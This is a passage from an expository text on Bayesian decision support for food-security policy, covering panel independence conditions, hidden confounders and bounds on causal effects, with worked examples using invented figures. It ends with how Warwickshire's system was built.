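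- The shared evidence leaves the panels' unknowns independent.

They give the example of a panel on food production and another on how nutrition affects children's school results. Each could reasonably accept that the other's data would not help it.

For new data sets, Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018), in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, reduce the question to a single test. The likelihood of the data x, meaning their probability for each possible value of the unknowns, must split into one factor per panel:

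l(θ | x) = l₁(θ₁ | t₁(x)) × … × lₘ(θₘ | tₘ(x))

Here tᵢ(x) is the part of the data that panel i uses. A system that starts out sound and distributed stays so if, and essentially only if, all the data it admits pass this test.

### How little each panel has to send

The system needs only a few numbers from a panel's model, even if the model is very large, because many common utility functions are polynomials in the outcomes. The average of a polynomial depends only on the outcomes' moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) up to the highest power in the function.

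Smith, Barons and Leonelli, in *Decision Focused Inference on Networked Probabilistic Systems*, give an example with two panels. One forecasts an index X of malnutrition among eleven-year-olds. The other predicts their test results with the model Y = θX + ε, where ε is random error with mean zero. The first panel sends the mean m and variance v of X under each policy. The second sends the mean μ and variance σ² of θ, and the variance τ² of the error. Then

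mean of Y = μm

variance of Y = σ²m² + τ² + v(μ² + σ²)

If the utility function contains no power of Y above the square, these two numbers settle the score.

Suppose Y is the number of marks lost through malnutrition, and the council's loss is the average of Y², so that large values of Y count more than proportionally. Let μ = 2, σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 9 (all figures are invented).

| Policy | Mean of X | Variance of X | Loss using means only | Full expected loss |
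| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School breakfasts | 10 | 4 | 400 | 451 |
| Shopping vouchers | 9 | 36 | 324 | 506 |

Vouchers reduce malnutrition more than breakfasts on average, but their effect is much less certain. An analyst who passed only the means from one panel to the next would choose vouchers, although breakfasts score higher in the full calculation. This mistake could happen in practice, since the builders of RODOS, a European system for nuclear emergencies, linked its modules by passing on only the means.

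Longer chains are solved in the same backwards order as the grant example. Leonelli and Smith (2015), in *Bayesian decision support for complex systems with many distributed experts*, developed algorithms in which panels pass expected utility scores to each other. Smith and colleagues work through a chain that runs from food production to distribution, availability and health, with a utility that depends on the square of each variable. The health panel starts by averaging over its own uncertainty, which leaves a formula containing only the mean and mean square of food availability. It passes this formula to the availability panel, which does the same for distribution, and so on until the production panel enters its own figures and gets a score. Smith and colleagues expected a useful food-poverty system to need a few hundred inputs in total.

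The 2017 paper by Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith generalises the method and weakens the condition it requires. If the score is a polynomial in the panels' unknowns, averages only need to factorise for the products that appear in the score, rather than the unknowns being fully independent. For example, the average of θ₁²θ₂² may need to equal the average of θ₁² times the average of θ₂². Computer algebra can list these products before the panels supply any numbers, so the panels know which independence assumptions they are accepting.

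One application of this method is to free school meals in Warwickshire, with health, education, social cohesion and cost as the four variables. With illustrative inputs, making more pupils eligible scores 1.87, no change 0.62 and making fewer eligible 0.51. The score has 36 terms if the utility adds up the four outcomes, but 3,869 if the value of one outcome may depend on the others. The longer version gives the same ranking (0.97, 0.37 and 0.16), but one of the health panel's unknowns appears to the eighth power instead of the second. Software handles this instantly, but few experts could judge an eighth moment directly, so the panel would need a full probability model to calculate it.

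A panel's mean and variance may not be enough when the utility function is not a polynomial. Smith and colleagues elicited such a function in Warwickshire for education, health and unrest, with the form 1 − exp(−cy). If the outcome y follows a normal distribution, the mean and variance are still enough, because the expected utility is 1 − exp(−c × (mean − ½ × c × variance)). For other distributions, the panel has to send more information.

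### Two panels and a contaminated food

Smith and colleagues show how the method can go wrong with an example about poisoned food. One panel estimates the probability that an item is contaminated, and the other the probability that safety controls fail. (The paper labels the second variable as controls that work, but its product with the first measures public exposure only if it marks a failure.) The panels agree that, once these two probabilities are known, contamination and control failure are unrelated. An experiment on 100 items then gives these counts:

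| | Controls work | Controls fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not contaminated | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Contaminated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The first panel sees only that 50 of 100 items were contaminated, and the second sees only that controls failed on 50 of 100. Both started with beliefs centred on 0.5, which these totals don't shift, so both report 0.5. The system multiplies the two and gives a probability of 0.25 that the public is exposed. The full table shows that only five of the 100 items were both contaminated and missed by the controls, so the probability should be about 0.05, and a council using the system would overestimate the danger fivefold.

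Smith and colleagues blame the panels' partial view of the data, but the agreed structure is also at fault. If contamination and control failure were unrelated, the supraBayesian would learn nothing from the table that she couldn't learn from the totals, and she too would arrive at 0.25. She gets 0.05 only by dropping the agreed assumption that they are unrelated. She has good reason to drop it, because controls failed on 90% of clean items and only 10% of contaminated ones.

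The remedy is to add an arrow from contamination to control failure. The second panel would then have to report how often controls fail on contaminated items, which is 5 in 50, and the system would calculate 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The full table would also pass the likelihood test, because the contamination total informs only the first panel and the failure rates within each row inform only the second. But neither panel could discover from its own totals that the arrow was missing.

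### Evidence that ties panels together

Some data make the panels' estimates dependent on each other even when the graph is right. Suppose the only record is that five of 100 items were both contaminated and missed by the controls. This is direct evidence about public exposure, which is the product of the contamination rate, estimated by one panel, and the controls' failure rate, estimated by another. A contamination rate of 50% with a failure rate of 10% fits the record well, and so does a contamination rate of 10% with a failure rate of 50%. If these were the only possibilities and equally likely, each panel would report an average of 30%, and the system would multiply them to get 9%, although the exposure rate is 5% in both cases. After this record, any new evidence about contamination should also change the second panel's estimate, so the panels can no longer work separately.

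Missing values have a similar effect. Suppose one panel is responsible for household incomes and another for food insecurity at each level of income. A survey respondent reports skipping meals but leaves the income question blank. The probability of that record is

P(low income) × P(insecure | low income) + P(adequate income) × P(insecure | adequate income)

This sum contains both panels' unknowns and does not split into a separate factor for each panel. A high rate of food insecurity among such respondents could mean that many of them are poor, or that poverty is unusually likely to make them food insecure.

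An unrecorded common cause produces the same kind of sum. If a factory closure lowers incomes and also damages health, and nobody has recorded which areas had closures, the probability of the data is an average over closure and no closure. The income panel's estimates and the health panel's then depend on each other. Smith and colleagues note in *Decision Focused Inference* that unobserved confounders can make it impossible to divide the unknowns between panels at all, and that missing values almost always violate the condition. Unobserved confounders and missing values are both common in household surveys.

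### Rules on evidence and what they cost

The proposed remedy is an admissibility protocol, a set of rules on which evidence may enter the system. Smith and colleagues compare it to Cochrane reviews in medicine, which exclude studies that do not meet agreed standards. In an IDSS, evidence must meet the usual quality standards, and each new data set must also keep the panels independent.

Panels can usually update their judgements separately when the data are complete records, in which every variable is observed. They can also do so with data from well-designed randomised experiments, provided that the agreed graph is causal. An experiment that sets a variable's parents to chosen values gives information only about that variable's conditional probability table, and in a causal graph the same table applies when nobody intervenes. One experiment can inform two panels if its design allows each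 panel's unknown quantities to be estimated separately.

However, the rules sometimes exclude good evidence. The count of five contaminated items that got through would be inadmissible, although it is the most direct measure of what the council wants to know. Smith and colleagues also imagine an unpublished study strongly indicating that forecasts of cancers after Chernobyl were greatly exaggerated. The relevant panel might find it compelling but still have to leave it out, because other scientists have not yet accepted it. The official scores can therefore differ from what the panels privately believe. Smith and colleagues accept this because a public body has to defend its reasons to outsiders, and they describe the result as a conservative benchmark for discussion.

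The protocol is most restrictive for food poverty, where randomised trials are scarce and much of the evidence comes from surveys with gaps. Panels can still use the excluded evidence to check the system's results without feeding it into the scores, or they can admit the data and use an approximation that keeps the panels' unknowns separate. Leonelli, Barons and Smith report that preliminary results with such approximations are encouraging, so long as analysts keep checking the agreed structure against the data.

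### Wrong panels and rival structures

Soundness means that the panels' judgements fit together, not that they are accurate. If the nutrition panel overestimates the effect of school meals on test results, a sound system will still carry the error into every score. Smith and colleagues say that the system is in no sense objective, and that it gathers what the participants are prepared to say when they trust each other's expertise.

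Under the theory's conditions, each panel can check its own model against its own data, but these checks can miss errors. In the contaminated-food example, both panels' estimates matched their totals perfectly, yet the score was five times too high. To catch such errors, Smith and colleagues propose comparing the system's predictions with what happens after a council adopts a policy, and in 2015 they planned to develop the method. It would test only the policy that the council chose, and outcomes such as exam results could take years to arrive. Smith and colleagues concede that revising the structure in time would be very difficult in a nuclear emergency.

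The theorems also assume an agreed structure and give no procedure for groups that cannot agree on one. The advice to draw a disputed arrow works when experts disagree about whether one variable affects another, but not when economists and sociologists disagree about the direction of the influence or which variables belong in the model. An analyst could score the policies under each rival structure. If the ranking is the same, the dispute does not affect the decision. If the ranking changes, the council has two coherent sets of scores, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

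## What a missing variable does to the scores

Panels can agree on a graph that lacks an important variable, and the scores will look just as precise. The harm depends on where in the graph the missing variable belongs. The council's grant is a sensitive test because the expected losses of its two options are so close, at 14 for doing nothing and 13.6 for paying the grant. These figures are again invented.

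### Omissions that leave the scores alone

Suppose the grant works by leaving fewer households without money at the end of the month. When prices are high, 25% of households run out of money if the council does nothing and 15% if it pays the grant. Of the households that run out, 80% are food insecure, and no other households are. A diagram that includes this step gives food insecurity rates of 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% and 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%. A diagram that omits it links the grant directly to those rates, so the scores are the same, provided that the experts estimate the overall probabilities correctly.

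Leaving out a cause of food insecurity is also harmless if that cause does not influence who gets a grant. A council that ignores food prices and uses the average insecurity rates of 14% and 9.6% still calculates the same losses, 14 and 13.6.

However, these shorter diagrams can score fewer policies. Without prices, the council cannot score the policy of paying the grant only after an alarming forecast, which had a loss of 13.02. Without the end-of-month step, it cannot work out the effect of paying the same money weekly. The shorter diagrams also go out of date sooner, because an overall probability can change when any of the steps it combines changes.

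### A hidden cause

Now suppose that half of the council's areas are hard-pressed, perhaps because a large employer has closed, and half are not.

| Area | Food insecure without the grant | Food insecure with the grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-pressed | 24% | 16% |
| Other | 4% | 3.2% |
| Average | 14% | 9.6% |

The averages are the same as before. In past years, though, officials sent grants to 90% of the hard-pressed areas and 10% of the others, and nobody recorded which areas were hard-pressed. Nine in ten of the areas with a grant were therefore hard-pressed, and their recorded food insecurity rate was 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 3.2% = 14.72%. In areas without a grant, the rate was 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 4% = 6%. If an analyst fills in the diagram from these records, the grant has a loss of 18.72 and doing nothing has a loss of 6, so the council would drop a scheme that cuts food insecurity by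 almost a third.

If the council had recorded hardship, the analyst could compare areas with the same level of hardship and weight the two kinds of area equally, which gives 13.6 and 14 again. The analyst could also find a better policy, which is to pay the grant only in hard-pressed areas. The grant costs four points and lowers food insecurity by eight points in those areas, but by less than one point elsewhere. Restricting it this way gives a loss of (16 + 4) / 2 + 4 / 2 = 12.

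Very mild targeting is enough to mislead the council. If officials had sent grants to 52% of hard-pressed areas and 48% of the others, the scores from the raw records would be 13.86 for the grant and 13.6 for doing nothing, which is the wrong order. The error can also make the grant look better than it is. If better-off areas were better at filling in application forms, and 90% of them got grants compared with 10% of hard-pressed areas, the scores would be 8.48 for the grant and 22 for doing nothing.

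Collecting the same records for longer would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong numbers. In a system with several panels, a hidden cause can also make the panels dependent on one another, which makes the problem worse.

### An uncounted consequence

A diagram may also lack an attribute that matters to the council. Applying for a grant might embarrass people or take staff away from helping families in other ways. If these harms are worth more than 0.4 points, doing nothing is better. A harm that is equally large under every policy adds the same amount to each loss, so it does not change the ranking.

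That last point holds only if the loss is a plain sum. Suppose ill health, which the diagram omits, is equally common under both policies but makes each point of food insecurity count 20% less. The losses become 11.2 for doing nothing and 11.68 for the grant, which reverses the ranking.

An analyst who cannot name the missing harm can still work out how large it would have to be to make doing nothing better than paying grants only in hard-pressed areas. Those grants have a loss of 12, and a harm of h points wherever the council pays a grant would raise this to 12 + h/2. The harm would have to exceed four points, ten times the amount needed to overturn the case for a grant in every area.

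### Shared causes and shared effects

Graph theorists have long required a causal graph to be causally sufficient, meaning that it contains every common cause of its variables. The diagram without hardship is not. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a matching requirement for utilities, value sufficiency, which a graph meets if it contains every shared effect of any two of its variables. In Vassend's example, a person sees no connection between drinking orange juice and taking a medicine, then learns that the two together cause a nasty side effect. The value of the juice now depends on whether they take the medicine.

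Suppose the council is also considering a school-meals scheme, which has a loss of 12 on its own. If the grant and the scheme don't affect each other, doing both should give a loss of 12 − 0.4 = 11.6. But if the grant lifts some families above the income limit for the meals, and losing those meals adds one point to the loss, doing both gives 12.6. The scheme alone is then the best choice, which a diagram with a separate branch for each measure could not show.

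Value sufficiency is what justifies adding up values one variable at a time. Vassend defines the value of x given y as the extra value that x contributes once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

In a value-sufficient graph, Vassend argues, a variable's children should screen off its value from everything except its own causes. The total value is then a sum with one term per variable:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | children of Xᵢ)

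If ten yes-or-no variables have at most two children each, the graph needs at most 80 values in total, compared with 1,024 for every joint outcome. Probability graphs work the same way, except that a variable's parents, rather than its children, screen it off.

Vassend illustrates the problem with an antibiotic that can cause an adverse reaction, especially in patients with a certain risk factor. If the reaction is in the graph, a doctor who takes its occurrence as given can ignore the risk factor when valuing the drug. Without the reaction, the risk factor still affects the drug's value, but no path in the graph accounts for this. A panel could check whether its experts value one measure differently depending on another. If they do, and the two measures have no common effect in the graph, one is probably missing. To repair the graph, the analyst only has to add the effect, elicit a value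 for it and revise the values of its direct causes.

This safeguard has two limits. First, a value-sufficient graph can omit a harm that only the grant causes, such as embarrassment, because it is not a shared effect. The council then has to include that harm in the value it places on the grant itself. Second, missing effects are harder to guard against than missing causes. If the council chose areas for grants by lottery, neither hardship nor any other cause could influence the choice, including causes nobody had thought of. The lottery would not help with outcomes that nobody records. Vassend leaves methods for coping with value insufficiency to future work.

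### Adjusting for a cause that nobody recorded

An analyst can sometimes remove the influence of a hidden cause by using recorded variables to block every back-door path. A back-door path is a route between policy and outcome that begins with an arrow into the policy. In the council's case, the path runs from the grant back to hardship and on to food insecurity.

Suppose officials never saw hardship directly and instead used a published index that marks eleven in twelve of the hard-pressed areas as deprived, and one in twelve of the others. They gave grants to 98% of marked areas and 2% of the rest, so 90% of hard-pressed areas and 10% of the others got one, as before. Grants depended only on the index. Marked areas with and without a grant therefore have the same mix of hardship, and comparing them is fair.

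| Area | Food insecure without the grant | Food insecure with the grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked as deprived | 22.33% | 14.93% |
| Not marked | 5.67% | 4.27% |
| Average | 14% | 9.6% |

The analyst gets the right averages without knowing which areas are hard-pressed. Paying the grant only in marked areas gives a loss of 12.3, close to the 12 the council could achieve if it knew about hardship.

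The result depends on the graph correctly showing how officials chose. Suppose they knew the areas personally and acted on hardship itself, and the index agreed with them eleven times in twelve. The index is then a proxy for hardship, so adjusting for it removes only part of the error. The analyst would estimate food insecurity at 12.42% with the grant and 9.6% without, for losses of 16.42 and 9.6, and would still reject the grant. The records contain the same index in both cases, so the analyst has to ask the officials how they chose.

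Gaps in the index would cause a further problem. In *Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independencies and Mechanism Shifts*, De Aguas, Henckel and colleagues (2025) studied medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and school test results in Norway, where some children had no earlier test score. Parents and doctors may make different treatment decisions when they don't have a score, so the missing score could itself affect treatment.

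Without a suitable variable to adjust for, even unlimited data may not settle which policy is better. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden cause U sets the treatment x to −U/2, and the outcome y is −x² + U². Since U always equals −2x, the observed data follow y = 3x². They would also do so if the outcome were x² + U²/2. If U has mean zero and variance one, setting x independently of U gives an average outcome of 1 − x² in the first model and ½ + x² in the second, so a treatment of zero is the best choice in the first and the worst in the second.

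### Bounds

An analyst who cannot find the effect can still calculate the range it must lie in. Half of the council's areas had a grant, and their food insecurity rate was 14.72%. If the other half had also had one, their rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. With a grant everywhere, the overall rate would therefore lie between 0.5 × 14.72% = 7.36% and 7.36% + 50% = 57.36%. With no grants, the same reasoning gives a range from 3% to 53%. The true values of 9.6% and 14% are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which policy is better.

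This approach is called partial identification, and the economist Charles Manski was an early advocate. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that the interval shrinks as the analyst adds assumptions, and may become a single number. Two assumptions are natural here. The first is that the grant never makes food insecurity worse. The second is that areas fall into a few types, that areas of the same type have the same rates, and that each type includes areas with and without a grant. Under the second assumption, an area without a grant would have had a rate of either 16% or 3.2% with one, because those are the only rates recorded among areas that got it.

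| Assumption | Food insecure if every area had the grant | Food insecure if none had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.36–57.36% | 3–53% |
| The grant never makes things worse | 7.36–10.36% | 10.36–53% |
| A few types of area | 8.96–15.36% | 5–15% |
| Both | 8.96–9.6% | 14–15% |

In the last row, the loss is 12.96 to 13.6 with the grant, including four points for its cost, and 14 to 15 without it. The grant is better throughout the range, although the analyst doesn't know what the hidden cause is. Neither assumption is enough alone. Real areas of the same type would differ, which would blur the pattern and widen the ranges. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) develops the idea of a few hidden types and obtains finite bounds even when the outcome has no upper limit.

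Other methods assume a limit on the strength of the hidden cause. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a model that sets a ceiling, Λ, on the factor by which a hidden cause can change the odds of getting the treatment. The raw records favoured doing nothing by more than 12 points, and that ranking holds for any Λ up to about 3.5. An analyst who thought a factor of three was generous would therefore report that the case against the grant was robust. But hardship raised the odds of a grant from even to nine to one, a factor of nine. The calculation shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the ranking, but the council has to judge from outside the data whether a cause that strong is plausible.

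An instrumental variable, something that affects who gets the grant but has no other connection with food insecurity, can also narrow the range considerably, as *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) notes. Suppose the council had chosen areas by lot and invited them to apply, and 80% of the invited areas had taken a grant. The invited areas would be typical of all areas, and the outcome with a grant would be unknown for only a fifth of them, instead of for half of all areas. The range for giving every area a grant would then be 20 points wide instead of 50.

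If the council has only a proxy for hardship, *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) gives bounds whose only assumptions about the proxy's errors are the method's basic ones, which already restrict how those errors can arise. The bounds depend on whether the analyst treats the proxy as connected with the choice of treatment or with the outcome, so this method too relies on a judgement about the graph.

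### Errors far from the outcomes

Many missing variables are several steps away from anything the council values, such as harvests on another continent. Wright and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness*, calculate how much an error in a remote variable can matter. They measure the difference between two probability distributions by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

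d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance d between two outcome distributions p and q equals the largest difference between any event's probability under p and its probability under q. If losses run from 0 to 100, using q in place of p changes the expected loss by at most 100 × d.

Wright and Smith then define the diameter of a conditional probability table as the largest distance between any two of its rows. The diameter ranges from 0, when the parents make no difference to the variable, to 1. An error in the parents' probabilities causes an error in the variable's probabilities of at most the diameter times the original error. In one example, the condition of trees depends on drought and rainfall, and the table's diameter is 0.7. Two experts whose probabilities for drought and rainfall are 0.125 apart can therefore differ by at most 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.0875 about the trees.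 The actual difference is 0.0555.

The diameters multiply along a chain of tables, so an error shrinks as it passes through each one. Three tables with diameters of 0.6 leave at most 22% of the original error. But errors shrink slowly if each step nearly determines the next. In a teaching example about native fish, the tables for river flow and crop yield both have diameters of 0.98, and four such tables in a row would leave up to 92% of the error. The tables that experts supplied on pollinating insects for the UK food-security system had diameters between 0.54 and 0.66.

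The council can use this to decide whether a remote variable is worth modelling. The grant is the better option as long as the probability of high food prices, which the council puts at 0.4, is above one third. Suppose foreign harvests affect local prices through three tables with diameters of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Even if the council were completely wrong about harvests, the probability of high prices would change by at most 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. It would still be at least 0.34, so the council can ignore harvests when choosing between these two options.

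Analysts can estimate the diameter before building the full tables. Wright and Smith suggest asking experts only for the probabilities in the best and worst cases, which are enough for an estimate. In the same way, an analyst can check how much would be lost by deleting an arrow. Removing drought as a cause of tree condition could change the table's probabilities by up to 0.6, while removing rainfall could change them by at most 0.2.

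The bounds assume that the graph is right and that the tables between the error and the outcome are accurate. If a poor harvest also put local farm workers out of work, it would affect households by a second route that the calculation for prices would miss. The bounds do not help with the hidden hardship, because it distorts the food insecurity table itself, by 5.12 points with the grant and 8 without, and no later table shrinks the error.

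### When to stop adding variables

Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of expected utility theory with subjective probabilities, thought that it applied only in a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how he explained the difference with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world one can always look before leaping, whereas in a large world some problems can be dealt with only when they arise. A council's budget belongs to a large world, since nobody can list everything that might affect families' food over the next year. Savage's distinction is a reason to be cautious about the scores, but it doesn't help an analyst decide what to put in the graph.

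Savage also held that a decision-maker's unstated considerations are already implicit in the small model, so spelling them out cannot change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) argues that more detail often does change the choice, and recommends enlarging the model over time. The grant example supports this view, since adding hardship to the model turned a rejection into an approval and then into a better policy. One objection is that a decision-maker who keeps changing models could be led into two commitments that together guarantee a loss. The paper replies that nobody would make the second commitment while still bound by the first. It does not specify when to stop enlarging the model.

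There can be good reasons to stop early. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses a decision-maker with limited memory, and calls a world big if it has many possible states relative to that memory. In some big worlds the best strategy is to ignore certain states and learn about the rest, which is never the best strategy in small worlds. A panel with a few days for meetings is in a similar position, but it still has to work out what to ignore.

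The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips proposed an explicit rule for when to stop revising a model. In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), he calls a model requisite if it is sufficient to solve the problem at hand. The people who own the problem build the model with a specialist and revise it when they are uneasy about its results. They vary the inputs to see whether this prompts new intuitions, and the model is requisite when none arise.

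The rule would probably work for the council if the officials who had allocated the grants were in the room. When they heard that food insecurity was more than twice as high in areas with grants, they would remember why they had picked those areas. Analysts who knew only the spreadsheet might feel no unease and stop with the wrong answer. Phillips's advice to include people with different views and let them argue therefore matters as much as the rule. People may also feel uneasy only about results they dislike. If the records had made the grant look effective, its supporters might have judged the model requisite straight away.

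The statisticians Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley offer a more quantitative test. The analyst puts a probability distribution on the error in each part of the model, then calculates how much knowing the errors would improve the decision on average. This is the value-of-information calculation from the price forecast, applied to the model itself. Suppose the council thinks its estimated loss of 13.6 for the grant is equally likely to be correct, two points too high or two points too low. If it knew which was true, it would choose the grant in the first two cases and do nothing, with a loss of 14, in the third. The expected loss would be (13.6 + 11.6 + 14) / 3 = 13.07, so improving the model is worth at most 0.53 points. If the work would cost more than that, the council should not do it.

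The test's weak point is the distribution of errors that the council assumes. With hardship missing from the model, the council believes that the grant is 12.72 points worse than doing nothing. If it allowed for errors of up to ten points, it would find that none could change its decision and would put the value of improving the model at zero. The test works for gaps that experts already suspect and whose size they can roughly estimate.

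In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, and who never considers that the moth could become a pest itself. Someone unaware of a gap can do nothing about it. But people can often tell that they are probably missing something, especially when a situation is new or complex, and they can learn this from past surprises. Steele and Stefánsson's example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. They suggest adding a column to the decision table for possibilities that the decision-maker suspects but cannot yet describe. A cautious person can then reject an option that looks better in every foreseen case and still maximise expected utility.

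They also argue that there is no general rule for which old beliefs to keep fixed when a new possibility is discovered. This seems to conflict with Vassend's local repairs, which leave most of the values in a graph unchanged. The two can be reconciled if local repair works only after the experts have accepted the enlarged graph, and deciding which old tables to trust under it is a separate task. After adding hardship, for example, the panel has to rebuild the whole food insecurity table.

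The extra column shows how large a lead a policy needs, but it does not identify which variable to add, and its probability is a judgement that no data can check directly. Suppose the unforeseen event would take ten points off the score in every area with a grant. Doing nothing would then score better than giving every area a grant if the council put the chance of the event above 4%. Grants for hard-pressed areas only would stay ahead of doing nothing until that chance passed 40%.

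## How the UK food-security system was built

Barons and colleagues built their system with Warwickshire County Council, a real council, unlike the invented one in the grant examples. The county, in the English Midlands, had about 549,000 people at the time. Barons (2015), in *Towards UK Decision Support for Food Security*, described the council's existing information on food security as largely paper-based. It consisted of maps and graphs of past and present conditions, and did not forecast how a jump in prices or a change in benefit rules would affect poor households.

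### From a literature search to an agreed graph

The team began by searching the literature. Britain had no regular national measure of household food insecurity until 2016, so much of the evidence came from the United States and Canada. In the American figures Barons collected, for example, 41% of households at or below the official poverty line were food insecure, compared with 7% of those with incomes at least 1.85 times the poverty line.

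The team then held a series of decision conferences, meetings in which a facilitator helps the people responsible for a decision to build a model of it together. No single council department is in charge of food security, so delegates came from twelve parts of the council, including public health, child poverty, education, emergency planning, renewable energy and libraries. Warwickshire Police also sent representatives. The academics presented the national picture, and the delegates explained how far it applied to Warwickshire. The academics turned these beliefs into a graph, then clarified what the delegates meant and revised the graph over several workshops until everyone accepted it.

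They also took drafts to specialists in nutrition, sociology, crop science and politics, who confirmed or corrected the parts they knew. The result broadly matched the structure in Rachel Loopstra's independently written doctoral thesis on Canada. The match is only partly reassuring, because the team had supplemented thin British evidence with Canadian research, including that thesis.

Barons's 2015 draft of the graph and the published version both have sixteen nodes, but they share only nine. The draft's other seven nodes were health, education, social cohesion, food availability, supply-chain disruption, demography and socio-economic status. The published graph replaces health and education with a single node for food security, and it adds oil costs, frost days, tax, benefits, employment and part-time work. Barons and colleagues do not explain the individual changes.

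### Starting from what the council values

The team first asked the officials which outcomes they cared about, then what directly influences those outcomes, then what affects those influences. Barons, Wright and Smith, in *Eliciting Probabilistic Judgements for Integrating Decision Support Systems*, describe the result as a series of levels. Health, an outcome, is on the first level. It depends on the cost of a basket of food, which depends on the supply of particular fruits, which depends on the number of pollinating insects, which depends on the weather and the environment.

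This order keeps the graph small. Almost everything affects food somehow, so a team that began with farming could draw thousands of nodes before it reached a household. A team that works backwards adds only quantities that could make one policy score differently from another. It stops at quantities whose values are known or that are too remote to affect the scores much. Analysts usually go one level further than necessary, in case it reveals a connection they have missed.

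Each quantity has to pass the clarity test, meaning that people could later agree on its value. The number of people with a poor diet next year fails because "poor" is open to dispute, but a count of the patients treated at specified hospitals in a given year for conditions including malnutrition passes.

To decide where the arrows go, the analyst asks the experts on each quantity what they would need to know to forecast it, and whether anything else would help once they knew that. If another quantity would not help, the analyst removes the arrow from it to the one being forecast.

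The team's rule is to draw a disputed arrow at first and test it later. This makes sense in a system made of regressions, like the published one, because an unnecessary arrow's coefficient can be estimated as close to zero, whereas leaving an arrow out fixes its coefficient at zero whatever the data. However, unnecessary coefficients also make the estimates less precise, especially with as little data as the team had. Barons and colleagues do not report which arrows, if any, the Warwickshire delegates disputed.

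The team's network for pollinating insects is an example of such redrawing. Academics drew the first version in 2014, with food plants, nesting sites and disease as the main influences on insect numbers. After a detailed literature search, they added several effects of weather. They then interviewed beekeepers, queen breeders, honey producers and government researchers, some of whom wrote corrections on the graph. The interviews led them to add the beekeeper's competence and a direct effect of weather, since colonies can die in a long or cold winter. No interviewees contradicted each other outright.

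The team also had to choose a time step for this network. They chose a year, although insects live for weeks, because farming follows an annual cycle and the main honeybee survey is annual. The full food-system model also has a yearly step, which suits council budgets. The drawback is that the model cannot distinguish winter from summer, although Smith and colleagues describe the food system as highly seasonal.

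### Sixteen nodes and nine panels

The team grouped the sixteen nodes into nine panels based on which organisations already held the relevant data and forecasts. For example, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was the natural choice for the weather panel, and the Treasury was one of several bodies that already forecast the economy. The table lists each panel, the yearly figures that represent it, and the variables the system uses to predict those figures.

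| Panel | Yearly figures | Predicted from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household income | Disposable income per person, less spending | Credit, tax, benefits, cost of living |
| Food costs | Consumer prices of nine food groups | Food production, food imports, energy costs |
| Credit, tax, benefits and employment | Household net lending; tax taken from incomes; cash benefits; male unemployment | The first three from unemployment; unemployment from part-time work and GDP |
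| Cost of living | Overall consumer prices; housing, water and fuel prices | Overall prices from food and housing; housing from energy |
| Food supply | Producer prices of food; food imports | Production from GDP and imports; imports from GDP |
| Oil and energy | Prices of liquid fuels; energy prices | Oil from GDP; energy from oil |
| Demography | Part-time workers who are ill or disabled | None |
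| Weather | Days of air frost | None |
| Economy | GDP | None |

The sixteenth node, food security, stands for two variables, health and education. The system predicts both from household income and food costs. None of the nine panels is responsible for this last step, although Barons's 2015 plan included panels on health and education.

An increase in the price of oil raises energy prices, which raise food prices and housing costs. Both raise the cost of living, which leaves households with less money after expenses. The oil price therefore affects the outcomes through food prices directly, through the effect of food prices on the cost of living, and through the effect of housing costs on the cost of living.

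This example uses invented coefficients. The oil index rises by 20 points, and each point adds 0.4 points to energy, which rises by 8. Each point on energy adds 0.5 points to food and 0.25 to housing, so food rises by 4 points and housing by 2. If the cost-of-living index rises by one point for each point on food or housing, it goes up by 6. If each of those 6 points cuts household income per person by £10, the total fall is £60.

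The health equation predicts the logarithm of the malnutrition rate, so a change of 0.01 in the result is a change of about 1% in the rate. Suppose that each pound of income lowers the logarithm by 0.0003 and each point on food prices raises it by 0.003. A £60 fall in income and a 4-point rise in food prices would then raise the logarithm by 60 × 0.0003 + 4 × 0.003 = 0.03, which is an increase in malnutrition of about 3%.

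The diagram has no arrow from energy costs to food security, so the team assumes that energy prices make no difference to health once income and food prices are known. A family that stops using its oven to save fuel might eat worse at the same income and food prices, and the model would not capture that effect.

Some of the arrows are also doubtful. The model predicts the price of oil from British GDP, but the British economy is too small to set world oil prices. World demand probably affects both British GDP and oil prices, which would make it a hidden common cause. A scenario that changed only British GDP would then wrongly change the predicted price of oil.

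The weather panel is meant to inform the food supply panel, yet the equation for food production contains only GDP and imports. Frost days therefore affect nothing else in the system, including the scores.

### The utility function

The team considered data from food banks as a measure of food insecurity but rejected them, because studies had found food bank use to be a poor guide to food poverty. Instead it used the four attributes that the Warwickshire officials had chosen. Let z₁ stand for education, z₂ for health, z₃ for social unrest and z₄ for the cost of the policy. The utility function is

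U(z) = a + bz₄ + [1 − exp(−c₁z₁)] + [1 − exp(−c₂z₂)] + [1 − exp(−c₃z₃)]

The team elicited the constants a, b, c₁, c₂ and c₃, but the published paper does not give their values.

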